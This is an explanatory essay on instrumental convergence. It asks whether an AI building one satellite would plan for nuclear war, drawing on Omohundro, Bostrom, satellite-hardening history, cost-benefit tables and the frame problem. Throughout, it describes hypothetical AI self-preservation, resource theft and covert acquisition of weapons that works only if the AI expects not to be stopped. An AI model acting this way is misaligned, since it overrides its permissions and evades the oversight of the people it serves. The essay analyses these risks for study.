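# Would an AI with a narrow task reason about unrelated threats?

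## What exactly is claimed about the AI that builds a satellite?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, serve almost any purpose, so capable AI systems with very different purposes would tend to pursue those same goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. An AI meant to rule a country would have obvious uses for an army, but it is much less clear whether the thesis also applies to an AI with a small, ordinary job.

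Suppose a company asks a highly capable AI to build and launch one communications satellite, and the AI knows enough to run the whole project. A nuclear war would wreck the project. One view is that the AI would therefore have to plan for nuclear war, including a retaliatory strike on the country where the factory is, and might go on to seek weapons or political control so that no war could stop the launch. The opposite view is that an order for one satellite, with a budget and a delivery date, gives the AI no reason to consider nuclear war.

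### Four claims inside the example

The alarming view bundles together four claims, and each needs more than the one before it.

The weakest claim is that the AI would notice an outside threat, meaning an event that the task does not mention but that could make the task fail. To notice the threat of war, the AI only has to know, as any engineer does, that wars happen and can destroy factories and launch sites.

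A further claim is that the AI would allow for the threat in its plan. Many things that could ruin a satellite project don't affect its plan, because they are too unlikely or because no decision depends on them. An engineer who knows that a war could close the launch site may still leave war out of the schedule, or may add a line to the contract so that the company doesn't owe damages if one breaks out.

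To protect the project with the means at hand, the AI also needs a measure that it has the resources to take and that is worth those resources. The engineer might take measures that nobody would object to, such as keeping a second copy of the design files in another city or paying for an option on a launch site in another country.

The example becomes frightening only with the further claim that the AI would acquire new means, such as weapons or control over the people who decide about war. This follows only if the new means would help the satellite more than the same effort spent on the satellite itself, the AI has a way to get them, and the benefit outweighs the resources and risk involved in trying. An engineer who bought missiles to protect a launch date, for example, would go to prison. There must also be nothing in the AI's goal or its permissions (the statement of which actions, tools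 and targets it may use) that weighs heavily enough against the attempt to prevent it.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. An AI that lists "nuclear war" among a project's risks has noticed the threat and may have allowed for it, as a careful project manager would, but this is not evidence that it would arm itself. Likewise, the AI might think of war even if there is a good argument that it would never arm itself.

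### Goals, maximisers and bounded tasks

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, here a working satellite. An instrumental goal is something the system pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal, such as a launch licence, a supply of solar cells, or a free week in a vacuum chamber. If the government abolished launch licences, the AI would have no further use for one. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but nobody needs a special urge to buy tickets, because wanting to go somewhere is reason enough to buy one.

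The example assumes that the company's order becomes the AI's final goal. The AI might instead have the final goal of doing whatever its operators want. Building the satellite would then be an instrumental goal, which the AI would drop if the operators changed their minds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more basic doubt about why an intelligent system should have desires at all, since it might play chess or direct air traffic without any. Gallow sets this doubt aside to test the rest of the argument, and the part of the example about missiles requires setting it aside too.

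A maximiser is a system that always picks the option with the highest expected score, however small the gain. If the score is 1 when the satellite works and 0 when it doesn't, a plan's expected score is the probability that the satellite works. Suppose an ordinary plan gives a probability of 0.950, and a second plan, in which the AI also buys the rocket company, gives 0.951. A maximiser takes the second plan, because the score doesn't include the price of the company. A satisficer is a system that accepts any option that is good enough. If its threshold is 0.95, it can accept the ordinary plan without looking further. But the definition also allows it to buy the rocket company, since that plan meets the threshold too.

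Those two terms describe how a system chooses, whereas "bounded" describes the task it has been given. A bounded task can be completed with limited effort, time and resources. Building one satellite is a bounded task, unlike building as many satellites as possible. Gallow has an even plainer case, an AI whose sole goal is to fetch you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Speed is part of that goal, so side projects such as hoarding resources or inventing advanced technology would only keep you waiting. A satellite takes years, which leaves more room for both threats and precautions. A maximiser can also have a bounded task, and that combination causes much of the trouble later on.

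### What Omohundro and Bostrom wrote

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) also opens with a job that sounds harmless, playing chess, and argues that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Omohundro holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argues that such systems will try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit and guard them against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

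*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the self-protection argument to the point that a robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, a war would stop the AI from building the satellite, so the AI should try to prevent the war or at least survive it. But trying could mean anything from keeping a spare copy of the drawings to seizing an arsenal, and the argument doesn't address the downsides of these actions. It therefore supports some kind of protection, but not specifically weapons.

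Omohundro's argument for that relies on the drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he predicts that the chess robot will break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources. He argues that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a goal concerning only chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives milder examples, in which the robot could use extra money for chess books and tutors, and a system can guard against destruction by spreading copies of itself over distant places. Storing a copy can count as either protecting itself or acquiring resources. An AI that stores a copy of itself on its owner's second server is using what it already has, but if it breaks into a stranger's server to do so, it is acquiring a resource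 by theft.

Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to argue that we should expect an AI to be a maximiser. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some score can lose resources and get nothing in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel. He thinks a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults unless the repair took too many resources. The argument only concerns whether preferences are consistent with each other, so it also allows for a system whose score stops rising after one satellite, or falls with every dollar it spends.

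Bostrom's statement is more general. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, writes that one can identify several things whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has nearly the same sentence, with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" at the end. (The step from "would help" to "would pursue" is one that Gallow disputes.) Bostrom lists five such goals, and each has a version for the satellite:

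- Self-preservation: an AI that someone shuts down halfway through cannot finish the satellite.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals: an AI whose owners rewrite it to care about bridges will probably not finish the satellite either.
- Cognitive enhancement: a better planner makes fewer mistakes.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into results: a lighter satellite is cheaper to launch.
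- Resource acquisition: more money and material allow more testing and more spare parts.

Weapons and political power are not on the list, though an AI might seek them to serve the goals that are. Bostrom mentions that an AI could spend surplus resources on backup systems or "perimeter defenses". He goes further in the case of a superintelligence, an AI whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, he argues, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since more computers yield more digits and the digits never run out. It would also have a reason, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". Human beings are possible threats, and they are also made of usable matter. The AI might cooperate with them while that yielded more digits, but it would destroy them once it expected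 to get more digits that way.

Bostrom attaches conditions to this that retellings tend to omit. His main case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that makes further resources very easy to get. He grants that agents without such technology may often find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. A company's AI that builds a satellite among governments, competitors and auditors could well be one of these agents, and then his argument about pi would not apply to it without changes.

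A more formal definition shows another limit to the thesis. Arbital's entry considers a very large collection of possible goals and, for each goal U, the plan with the highest expected value of U. A type of plan, such as "gather more resources", is convergent if the best plan belongs to that type for at least 90 per cent of the goals, a threshold the entry calls arbitrary. Convergence in this sense is a claim about most goals, so it is useful when nobody knows what an AI's goal is. With the satellite, we know the goal, or assume we know it, so the best plans for most other goals are irrelevant. The entry gives the example of someone who treasures one particular oak and will not fell it for timber, however many other goals that would serve.

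### Three meanings of "narrow"

People on both sides call the satellite task narrow, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Sometimes "narrow" describes an AI's ability. An ordinary chess program is narrow in this sense. Its goal is a condition on the positions of the pieces and its only actions are legal moves, so it cannot take its off switch into account. The chess program would be a fair reply to Omohundro if he were describing "AIs of the kind we already have", as a sceptical blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), takes him to be. That reading is understandable, since his lecture includes all the systems his audience had been discussing that week, but only on the condition that they become powerful through learning and self-improvement. According to Arbital, such a system will see more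 computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and does better with more of it, or if training has rewarded it for behaviour that happens to have the same effect.

The AI that builds a satellite cannot have only narrow abilities. To do the whole job, it must deal with suppliers, insurers and export law as well as orbits, and if it can understand export law, it can also understand a news report about a missile test.

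"Narrow" can also describe the subject matter of a goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is as intelligent as an AI can be, but whose goal is only to calculate the digits of pi. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. So an AI with a narrow goal can have broad knowledge. A goal about one satellite determines what the AI is trying to bring about, but doesn't limit which facts affect whether it succeeds. This is the strongest argument for expecting the AI to think about war, though it supports the claim that the AI would notice the threat far more than it supports any other claim.

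Lastly, a goal can be narrow in amount. Pi has no last digit, so an AI that wants digits can always use another computer. One satellite is a fixed quantity, but the AI might still continue after the satellite worked. Bostrom gives a similar example in a footnote about an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After the thirty-second, a maximiser could use extra resources to check that there really were 32 and that all met the specification, and then to check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the AI would go on checking and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as this used up nothing it cared about and it expected no other action to add more. Similarly, the satellite AI could keep verifying the signal, or keep strengthening the ground station against ever less likely attacks.

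The paperclip case requires both a maximiser and the absence of any relevant cost. If the AI is a satisficer, or if its goal subtracts something for each dollar and each day spent, it can stop testing. A goal of a limited amount also needs a time limit, which "one working satellite" does not specify. A war ten years after the first signal from orbit matters to the task if the satellite has to work for fifteen years, but not if the task ends with that signal.

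## When does a nuclear threat belong in a plan for a satellite?

Satellite engineers have faced this question since 1962, when a nuclear explosion not aimed at any satellite ruined several. Their practice bears on two of the four claims about the AI: that it would allow for an outside threat in its plan, and that it would protect against the threat with the means it was given. Engineers do both for some military satellites but neither for most commercial ones, and their knowledge of nuclear weapons explains little of the difference.

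### The explosion of 1962

On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, count 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks. They conclude that the test definitely damaged at least eight of them. There may have been more, since neither superpower published much about its military satellites.

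A nuclear explosion in space emits a burst of X-rays that can damage any satellite in direct line of sight. A slower effect also reaches satellites on the far side of the Earth. Radioactive fragments of the bomb give off electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps, and satellites that pass through them absorb a little more radiation on every orbit. The Earth already has natural belts of such particles, the Van Allen belts, and the Starfish Prime test made the inner belt far more intense. The extra radiation from this and several other American and Soviet tests of that period lasted from a month to several years.

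Two small American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, each lost 22 per cent of its solar cell current within about four weeks of the explosion. Transit 4B stopped working after 24 days and TRAAC after 36. Telstar, which relayed television and telephone calls across the Atlantic, launched the day after the explosion. One of its two command decoders began to fail in August. Engineers revived it for a while by changing the commands they sent, but the whole command system failed permanently in February 1963, and laboratory tests traced the fault to radiation damage in a few transistors.

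American scientists had expected the explosion to create a radiation belt and had instruments in orbit to measure it, but they underestimated its strength. A Telstar scientist named Brown told Scientific American that the flow of electrons was a hundred times what anyone had predicted.

A planner can protect a satellite against a nuclear explosion without thinking of one. Canada's Alouette 1, launched that September, lost some performance but kept working because its designers had built in more margin than it needed. Conrad and colleagues suggest that Soviet satellites may have done better than American ones because their electronics sat in thick pressurised containers, which the designers had chosen for cooling.

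Much smaller weapons might do similar harm. *High Altitude Nuclear Detonations (HAND) Against Low Earth Orbit Satellites ("HALEOS")* (2001), a Pentagon briefing by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, estimates that a single bomb of 10 to 20 kilotons could disable every low-orbit satellite not specifically hardened, over weeks to months. In one of its models, a 10-kiloton explosion above Japan disables two kinds of satellite within two to four months. The agency adds that its estimates of the radiation doses could be four times too high, in which case the explosion might barely shorten the satellites' lives. More recently, Defense One (2026) reports on a US Space Command wargame about a nuclear weapon in space, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain taking part.

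### Who decides whether to harden a satellite

Hardening means building a satellite to keep working under more radiation, with shielding, tougher microchips and circuits that can withstand a surge. Every satellite has some hardening, because it would be useless if it couldn't withstand the natural radiation in its orbit, and designers know roughly how much to expect.

Satellite engineers plan for nuclear explosions only when a customer asks them to. In 1980 American engineers put a test satellite called STARSAT in a vacuum chamber and exposed it to X-rays that came up a pipe from a nuclear explosion about 1,000 feet underground. One circuit malfunctioned, and they traced the fault to the test equipment. Tests like this were expensive, and the government kept them for military satellites with critical missions.

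Conrad and colleagues describe hardening as mature engineering whose use depends on "priorities set by the government or commercial customer". A commercial operator wants to earn its money back within a few years, before a competitor launches a better satellite. Hardening against even one nuclear explosion would make the satellite more expensive and perhaps less capable, and an explosion would also hit competitors' satellites. Conrad and colleagues expect most operators to discount the risk. A defence ministry instead compares the cost of hardening with what it would lose if the satellite failed during a war.

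In the example, a company has ordered a communications satellite from the AI. If the AI followed ordinary practice, it would design for natural radiation and not for nuclear war, unless the company asked for more. It could also ask whether the company wants that protection. Conrad and colleagues think an operator with military customers should tell them if it has chosen not to harden its satellites, and an AI could likewise tell the company if its design isn't hardened.

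Whether a nuclear threat belongs in the plan depends as much on the satellite's orbit as on the customer. Many communications satellites sit in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up, where natural radiation is already severe and designers allow for it. According to Conrad and colleagues, only an explosion of around 10 megatons or a direct attack would seriously threaten them. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up are at risk from far smaller bombs. A war could also end a mission in either orbit by disabling the one or two ground stations that control a typical satellite. In that case, a second station in another country might protect the service better than any change to the satellite.

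Estimates of the cost of hardening seem to conflict. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency lists American military satellite programmes that spent between 1 and 8 per cent of their budgets on it, and puts the extra cost of surviving the trapped radiation at 2 to 3 per cent of a satellite's cost. But *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this level of protection "cost-prohibitive" for commercial satellites. According to the security news site HSToday, RAND's *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025) also finds that commercial companies cannot practically protect their satellites well enough.

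Part of the gap may come from what each source means by enough protection, since the price rises with the strength of the explosion the satellite has to survive. But even 3 per cent can be too much. In an example with invented figures, a satellite costs $200 million, and hardening it at 3 per cent costs $6 million. If the operator puts the chance of losing the satellite to a nuclear explosion at 1 per cent over its working life, perfect protection saves $2 million on average, so the operator should decline it. A defence ministry that would count the same loss as $2 billion saves $20 million on average, so it should pay for the hardening.

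That calculation needs a probability, and specialists have disagreed about whether to ask for one. In assessing the vulnerability of satellites, Conrad and colleagues consider whether an adversary could set off such an explosion and leave aside whether one would. A panel of the Federation of American Scientists insists on separating vulnerability from threat, because a threat implies an intention to do harm. Conrad and colleagues' approach has some merit for a government preparing for the worst case. But someone deciding how much of a budget to spend also needs the likelihood, because nearly everything in a satellite project is vulnerable to something.

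### When a project adds to the danger

A satellite project can also make a nuclear strike slightly more likely. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. According to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, the rocket reached 1,453 kilometres on a path that included an air corridor between the missile silos of North Dakota and Moscow. Russian nuclear forces went on alert, and President Boris Yeltsin was given the briefcase used to command them.

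In remarks quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning system, explained that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same in the first stage of flight. To the officers on duty, this rocket looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, reports that the message never reached the officers, for unknown reasons.

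The tension lasted a few minutes and nobody fired a missile, so we can infer little from the incident about how likely a war was that morning. But it gives anyone planning a launch a reason to think about nuclear war. They can guard against it by sending a message and then phoning to check that the right people have read it. An AI running the launch would have good reason to make that call.

Protective measures can provoke people too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes how American missile defences spurred Russia to invest in missiles that could evade them. It also links Golden Dome, the newest American programme, to Russian work on nuclear weapons that could threaten large groups of satellites. These include private satellites, because Russian planners assume that the American military would use them. SpaceNews quotes a warning from an Atlantic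 Council report that the usefulness of commercial satellites to Ukraine could persuade Russia to explode a nuclear weapon in low orbit. If so, a company that sells capacity to an army gives somebody a new reason to attack its satellite.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency compared several ways to deal with such an explosion, and three of them resemble the choices open to the AI. One was to replace the lost satellites with spares kept on the ground. In the agency's model, a lightly hardened replacement fails quickly if it is launched into low orbit within a year of the explosion, and it has a nearly normal lifetime only if it is launched after 18 to 24 months. Insurance against acts of war was available for 25 to 30 per cent of programme costs.

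Another choice was to deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. The agency doubted that such threats would be credible, even from the United States. An explosion in space might kill nobody, which makes nuclear retaliation hard to justify. The damage would appear slowly, and the attacker could call the explosion an accident. The satellites might also be damaged incidentally in a war between two other countries. A threat of economic sanctions might even encourage an attack.

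The briefing ends by recommending more hardening, with government subsidies or purchasing rules to persuade the operators. So even a government that already had a nuclear arsenal preferred to protect its satellites with better microchips.

### A rule for choosing protection

The agency asked which measure would do the most good for its cost and with the least uncertainty. Stated more exactly, a protection is worth taking if the loss it prevents exceeds its cost plus any new risk it creates. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that the threat destroys the project without the protection, and q the chance with it. Let C be the resources that the protection uses up, and r the chance that the protection itself ruins the project, for instance because the authorities find out about it and step in. Then the protection is worth taking when

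V × (p − q) > C + V × r × (1 − q)

The factor (1 − q) is there because nobody can stop a project that the war has already destroyed. It is close to 1 when the threat is unlikely, so one can usually leave it out.

When several measures pass this test, the planner should compare what each gains after costs. Doing nothing scores zero, and it wins if every measure scores less. The threat then has no effect on the design, even though the planner has thought about it. (Thinking also takes time and effort, but the example below treats the calculation as free.)

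The rule counts only losses to the project. Harm to other people counts only if the goal covers it or if someone's reaction to it puts the project at risk. Law and conscience would rule out many harmful measures before a human engineer calculated anything. The example leaves out conscience to see what ordinary self-interest alone would lead to.

### The satellite in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A satellite is worth 100 units if it works for its full 8 years and nothing if it fails sooner. Each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion ends the mission. The chance of this happening within 8 years is 1 − 0.999⁸, or just under 0.8 per cent, so the expected loss is about 0.8 units, which is the most that any protective measure could gain.

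The AI considers three measures. Hardening halves the yearly hazard and costs 0.3 units. A spare satellite cuts it by 75 per cent and costs 2 units. Weapons cut it by 87.5 per cent, a generous assumption given the Pentagon's doubts about deterrence. They cost 50 units and bring a 20 per cent risk that someone stops the AI and the project with it.

| Measure | Expected nuclear loss | Loss prevented | Resources used | Loss from being stopped | Net gain |
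|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardening | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Spare satellite | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Weapons | 0.10 | 0.70 | 50 | 20 | −69.3 |

Hardening is the best option, but only by a small margin. If it cost 0.5 units instead of 0.3, or if the hazard were 0.07 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the AI's best choice would be no protection. A real engineer's estimates could easily be off by that much. Conrad and colleagues put the uncertainty in predictions of trapped radiation at a factor of ten under the best of circumstances, and nobody has a good estimate of how often such explosions will happen.

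The result for weapons is much less sensitive to the assumptions. If the hazard were ten times as high, at 1 per cent a year, the expected loss would rise to 7.7 units and the spare would become slightly better than hardening, at about 3.7 units net against 3.5. Weapons would then prevent a loss of 6.7 units, but using them would mean giving up 50 units and accepting a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

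### Which assumptions make weapons the best choice?

Suppose the AI gives no weight to the resources it uses. This would be true of a maximiser whose goal mentions only the satellite, as long as the resources had no better use inside the project. A designer could try to prevent this by including a penalty for resource use in the goal. Without one, the spare beats hardening by 0.6 units to 0.4, because the extra resources it needs no longer count against it. Weapons are still a much worse choice, because a 20 per cent risk of failure is far worse than the 0.8 per cent risk they were meant to reduce.

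Suppose the risk of being stopped also falls, from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Weapons are now slightly better than the spare, at 0.69 units against 0.6. The lead is so small that the spare is better again if the risk rises above roughly 0.1 per cent. In practice, an AI that tried to buy missiles without permission would have to be remarkably confident of its secrecy to put the risk that low.

If the risk is small and resources are not free, dealing with weapons is not worthwhile over 8 years, because it takes 50 units to prevent a loss of less than one.

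A longer task changes the results more. If the satellite has to work for 1,000 years, the chance that a nuclear explosion ends the mission rises from under 1 per cent to about 63 per cent. When the calculation includes resource costs again and keeps the small risk of being stopped, every measure is better than doing nothing. The spare does best, with about 39 units net, compared with about 24 for hardening and about 1.5 for weapons. No satellite lasts that long, and no single payment would keep a spare ready for that long, but the exaggeration makes the effect of time easy to see.

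The table gives the net gain in units for every combination of the three assumptions.

| Length of task | Resources | Risk of being stopped | Hardening | Spare | Weapons | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Costly | 20% | 0.1 | −1.4 | −69.3 | Hardening |
| 8 years | Costly | 0.01% | 0.1 | −1.4 | −49.3 | Hardening |
| 8 years | Free | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −19.3 | Spare |
| 8 years | Free | 0.01% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | Weapons |
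| 1,000 years | Costly | 20% | 23.6 | 39.1 | −16.2 | Spare |
| 1,000 years | Costly | 0.01% | 23.6 | 39.1 | 1.5 | Spare |
| 1,000 years | Free | 20% | 23.9 | 41.1 | 33.8 | Spare |
| 1,000 years | Free | 0.01% | 23.9 | 41.1 | 51.5 | Weapons |

Plans with weapons do better in the two rows where resources are free and there is almost no risk that anyone stops the AI. Bostrom's superintelligence with the goal of calculating pi meets both conditions, but a company's AI meets neither, because it has a budget and suppliers and must apply for an export licence.

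So far the AI has had to choose a single measure. If it can combine them and their effects multiply, hardening and a spare together leave one eighth of the hazard, the same as weapons do. The two measures cost 2.3 units together and give nobody a reason to step in. A maximiser with free resources and a tiny risk of being stopped would still add weapons to gain about 0.08 units, just as it would buy the rocket company for a slightly better chance of success.

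When resources aren't free, weapons add very little once the cheaper measures are in place. In the 8-year task, if the AI has already hardened the satellite and has a spare, and there is a small risk of it being stopped, weapons are worth buying only if they cost less than 0.08 units, which is under a thousandth of the satellite's value. In the 1,000-year task, the limit is about 10 units. Weapons cost 50, so the AI would still harden the satellite, keep a spare and go without weapons. But this limit is more than a hundred times higher than in the short task, so the longer a task lasts, the more weapons can cost and still look worthwhile.

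## How would a reasoner decide which threats to ignore?

The comparison of hardening, spares and weapons assumed that nuclear war was already on the AI's list of threats. A real planner first has to pick it out from countless things that could ruin a satellite, and has to ignore nearly all the others or it will never finish the plan. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s. It matters mostly for the weakest of the four claims, that the AI would notice an outside threat.

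### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. Early planning programs stored their knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduced what each action would do, but they had trouble deducing what it would leave unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a planner paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that the move changed its colour.

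A programmer could write a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but a planner with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. One general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it has would be better. Classical logic can't express this rule, because new facts never cancel old conclusions in it. The conclusion that an object kept its color when it was moved, for example, has to be withdrawn if the object was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers developed logics that allow a program to withdraw conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this narrow, technical problem as more or less solved.

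Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how anyone can make a decision based on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces this problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room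 listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

A satellite planner that reasoned like R1 might put the only ground station next to a missile base without considering what would happen to the station in a war. One that reasoned like R2D1 would miss the launch date because it was still confirming that details such as the colour of the factory gate were irrelevant.

Dennett argues that more knowledge would not have saved these robots. Even if R1D1 had the correct probability of every effect of its actions, it would still have to find the effect involving the bomb in time. He notes that people know opening the refrigerator doesn't cause a nuclear holocaust in the kitchen, but nobody checks this before making a sandwich. He concludes that a planner needs to ignore most of what it knows without examining it all first.

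McCarthy later wrote about threats that a task doesn't mention. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone trying to solve it suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. After hearing the intended solution, the same person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy's method, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply that something does. If the program then learns of a leak, it drops the assumption.

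McCarthy points out that in real life, unlike in a puzzle, the assumption is only a conjecture. A program could act on it at once, or first look for facts that might upset the plan. By this method, the satellite AI could leave war out of its plan until it learned a fact that made war relevant, such as a missile test near the launch site or an order from an army. The assumption is riskier for war than for sea monsters, because nuclear explosions have ruined satellites.

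Probabilities alone don't solve the problem. McCarthy observes that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider sea monsters or how likely such monsters are.

### When is a thought worth having?

Perhaps the robots failed because their designers expected too much of them. The economist Herbert Simon made a similar complaint about economics. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticised the usual picture of an "economic man" who can calculate which of his options is best. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes it as a way of searching, so it is a rule for thinking as well as for choosing. Once the AI has a good enough plan, it can stop looking for a better one.

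Suppose a plan is good enough if the satellite has at least a 95 per cent chance of working. If the AI estimates the chance at 97 per cent before considering war, a war risk of just under 0.8 per cent still leaves the plan above the standard, so the AI can ignore war. If the estimate is 95.1 per cent, the same risk pushes the plan below the standard. The AI therefore needs at least a rough idea of the risk to know whether it can ignore it.

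Satisficing can also let a planner consider more threats. The Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes two ways for a planner to cope with limited computing power. It can find the best answer in a simplified model of the world, or a good enough answer in a more realistic one. An AI that looks for the best plan may have to leave wars out of its model to finish the calculation, while one that accepts a good enough plan can include them.

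But Simon's rule doesn't specify how much thought a better plan is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this question in 1967 with an example quoted in *Bounded Rationality*, another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Standard decision theory requires them to calculate the digit first, which is wasteful if the calculation costs more than the prize.

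The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more exact answer in the early 1990s, which they called the value of computation. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains it, the value of a computation is

expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

The improvement includes whatever the reasoner gains by continuing to think well afterwards. When no available computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and take the option that looks best.

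### A minute on nuclear war

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer's plan for a satellite leaves out hardening against nuclear explosions. There is a 2 per cent chance that hardening would be worth it, in which case it would gain the company $1 million. One minute of thought about nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall of leading the engineer to add hardening that turns out to be worth it, so the minute is worth $1,000 on average. If the engineer's time costs $2 a minute, this is an excellent use of it.

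Further minutes are worth less because the engineer has the most useful thoughts first. If each minute is worth half as much as the one before, the ninth is worth $3.91 and the tenth $1.95, so the engineer should stop after nine.

How severe a threat is matters less here than whether thinking about it could change the plan. A war that destroyed the company, its customers and every launch site on Earth would be the worst event on the list, but thinking about it would be useless if no version of the plan would do any better than another. Thinking is most useful when a decision is close. For the satellite, the decision about hardening was close and the one about weapons was not, so the AI has more reason to recheck its figures for hardening.

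The time a reasoner spends thinking can matter more than the wages paid for it. If the engineer first thinks of war during the countdown, and a minute's delay costs $10,000, even one minute of thinking about war isn't worth the delay. Dennett's robots were also short of time, because a bomb was about to go off. A satellite project takes years, so its planner has time to think about many more things.

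### What happens when thinking is cheap?

Suppose an AI can do the same minute's worth of thinking for 1 cent. It should then continue through the seventeenth minute, which is worth about 1.5 cents. The AI's thinking is 200 times cheaper than the engineer's, but the AI spends less than twice as long on nuclear war because each minute is worth much less than the last. If the value of further thought fell more slowly, the difference in time would be larger.

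In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that an ideal reasoner performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing for certain whether hardening was worth it could add 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000, to the plan's expected value. The limit is therefore 10,000 minutes of thought for the engineer and 2 million for the AI. Both stop long before that, but the limit is inversely proportional to the cost of thought.

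These limits hold only on average. Hay and colleagues also show that an ideal reasoner can sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. This can happen when the evidence keeps balancing out, so one more simulation always seems worth running. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, and the reasoner is certain to stop eventually.

When thinking costs less, the larger difference is in how many threats are worth considering. The engineer shouldn't start on a threat if the first minute of thought is worth less than $2, whereas the AI should start if that thought is worth more than a cent. Those threats could include a volcanic eruption that closes the airspace on the day the satellite is due to fly to the launch site, or the bankruptcy of a supplier's supplier. So a fast AI might consider nuclear war in nearly every large project, even if its goal is ordinary and it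 isn't especially worried about war.

An AI can consider war without coming close to seeking weapons. When computation is cheap, evaluating a plan to buy missiles costs less, but the missiles cost the same and someone is just as likely to stop the project. The AI could spend a few cents evaluating the plan and reject it for the same reasons as before. However, an AI can't choose an option it never thinks of, so examining more options gives it more chances to find a harmful one that scores well. It also has more chances to find an inexpensive, harmless protection or a flaw in the harmful plan.

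### How does a threat come up at all?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". One answer is to use the value of computation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor also objected that limiting how much a reasoner thinks doesn't explain how to tell what is relevant. In principle, anything could be relevant to anything. To estimate the value of spending a minute thinking about nuclear war, the AI must already have thought of nuclear war, and making the estimate also takes thought.

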